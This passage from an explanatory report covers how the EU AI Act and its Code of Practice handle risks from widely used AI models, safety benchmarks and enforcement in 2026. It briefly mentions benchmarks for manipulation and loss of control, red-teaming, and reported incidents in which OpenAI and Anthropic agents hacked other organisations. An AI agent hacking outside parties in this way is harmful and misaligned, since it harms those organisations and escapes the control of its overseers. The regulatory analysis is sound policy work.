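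The study rejects easier ways of measuring how many people use a model in a given month. Downloads, internet searches and news coverage show only its popularity. Surveys would be expensive to repeat, and most people do not know which version of a model they are using. Only the companies that provide access have good data, and the study leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand that they report it.

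The researchers propose two thresholds. A company would have to report once it had perhaps thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards a model's classification only at a much higher level, probably millions of users. The researchers suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds, because there is little public information on how many people in the EU use each model.

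Even an accurate count of each model's users would not reveal monoculture. If the threshold were 5 million users and three companies each had a similar model with 4 million, no model would reach it, although up to 12 million people could receive the same wrong advice. The count also doesn't show what people ask, so ten million people who want help with homework would be counted the same as ten million who want voting advice.

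### Risks from ordinary models that many people use

Röttger and colleagues argue that some risks arise from wide use, even if a model is far from the most advanced. A slight political bias could shift public debate. Stereotypes in a model's stories could reinforce prejudice, and a preference for American customs could make cultures more alike. False statements about subjects such as climate change could spread misconceptions. In each case, the effect on one person may be tiny, but millions of people are exposed to it.

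The researchers accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so these harms are probably less severe than those of dangerous capabilities. But they consider it almost certain that the harms are already happening, which they infer from how widely people use the models rather than from measurements. Researchers have found shared leanings and repetitive answers in many models, but the evidence that these change society is weaker.

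The study also concludes, based on the third draft, that most duties in the Code are general enough to reduce such harms if the Commission classified a model partly because of its reach. For example, a provider could report tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. But the draft gave reach little prominence, and the four risks that providers had to assess all came from advanced capabilities. The final Code keeps those four but is somewhat firmer about other risks. The draft listed them "for potential consideration", while the final version directs providers to draw on them.

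### What safety benchmarks can add

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a second study for the Joint Research Centre, explains why capability scores are not enough to identify risky models. A very capable model may be safe, while a less capable one may readily help with a cyberattack. Safety benchmarks test directly for harmful behaviour. On AI Luminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models failed more than 10% of the time.

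These benchmarks use fixed sets of questions, which can miss unexpected interactions, and skilled attackers can find ways around the behaviour they test. Many cover only one narrow subject or contain unreliable questions written by language models. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Vanschoren therefore recommends adding human testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring models after release.

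He proposes two rounds of testing to keep costs down. In the first, every general-purpose model would take a cheap capability test and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control, which might use simulated conversations. Models that exceed a threshold, or that companies intend for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would get more thorough safety tests. The Commission could then classify a model by its capabilities and harmful tendencies together.

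A weak but popular model could pass the first round. Vanschoren expects low capabilities to limit widespread harm, but according to the study on reach, which he co-authored, a model does not need advanced capabilities to cause it. He presents reach as a third criterion, which would have to identify weak but popular models. A better safety benchmark would not replace this criterion, because most safety benchmarks also score answers one at a time.

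### Using data from one release to assess the next

Companies that have signed the Code meet the AI Office in a taskforce. In March 2026, the taskforce discussed manipulation scenarios. On 17 July, the AI Office explained how data on real-world use could help monitor models after release and assess systemic risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

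Usage data collected after a model's release come too late for testing that model before release, but they can inform tests of its successor. OpenAI already uses conversations this way by replaying them. Usage data could also show how many people ask for voting advice or how many agents share a workspace. Tests of collective risk need these numbers, which benchmarks don't provide. Under the Code, providers should collect information on a model's effects after release, but they can choose their methods, from user feedback to studies with universities.

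The July meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a company considers going further because competitors have released potentially unsafe models. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. They would be especially unsuitable for monoculture. A company could argue that its model adds little risk because rival models already make the same mistakes, but in the example of the ten employers, the last few to adopt the shared model caused most of the harm.

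### The dispute over which risks count

In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter defended its focus on the most advanced capabilities, calling the link to those capabilities the core of the legal definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. They therefore asked the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier for providers to contest their classification, and state that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

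Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, objected that the Code paid too little attention to harms to society. The Center has since gained some influence over how the Commission applies the Act. In November 2026, the deputy director of its European branch became one of two co-chairs of the AI Act Advisory Forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

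The drafters' reading better fits the wording of Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be linked to high-impact capabilities in every case. But their reading makes it hard to explain why the Act lets the Commission classify a model by its number of users. The definition fits best with the classification rules on the broad reading, under which a risk counts if the most advanced models cause it, even if other models do too.

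A narrow focus is also more practical. Röttger and colleagues point out that a wider one would burden more companies, make the rules more politically contentious and require the authority to hire experts on social effects as well as on security. The AI Office is short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the drafters wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit, and that its evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026.

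These reasons are stronger objections to covering more companies than to covering more risks. OpenAI and Google already have to assess their most advanced models, and they also run some of the most popular chatbots. Asking them to measure how varied their models' answers are, or how groups of agents behave, would bring no new company under the rules. The test of agent groups whose cost was estimated earlier would be a small expense for either company.

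### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier stressed in September that it can also recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen, 2026).

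The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office could easily challenge a provider that signed the Code and then skipped one of the four mandatory risks. To challenge a provider over a collective risk outside those four, it would first have to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's announcement went beyond the four and included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

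The first formal cases under the AI Act will probably concern hacking by AI agents rather than risks that arise only from wide use. In October, the AI Office was looking into incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations, while lawyers disputed the Act's scope (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The OpenAI incident involved many cooperating agents, so a case could lead the AI Office to examine how providers test groups of agents. But cyberattacks and loss of control are already mandatory subjects of risk assessment, so the case would not need to settle whether reach alone can make a risk systemic.

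The Code's rules on reporting incidents also suit sudden events better than gradual ones. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The report must give dates, the victims and the chain of events. A provider could supply these details for a person who had a mental health crisis while using a chatbot, but not easily for a population whose writing had slowly become more alike. No particular event would trigger a reporting deadline for such a gradual change.

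A separate part of the Act covers hiring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk uses. The EU has postponed the rules for these uses until December 2027. The rules apply to each system separately, so ten employers could each use a compliant tool and all reject the same applicant.
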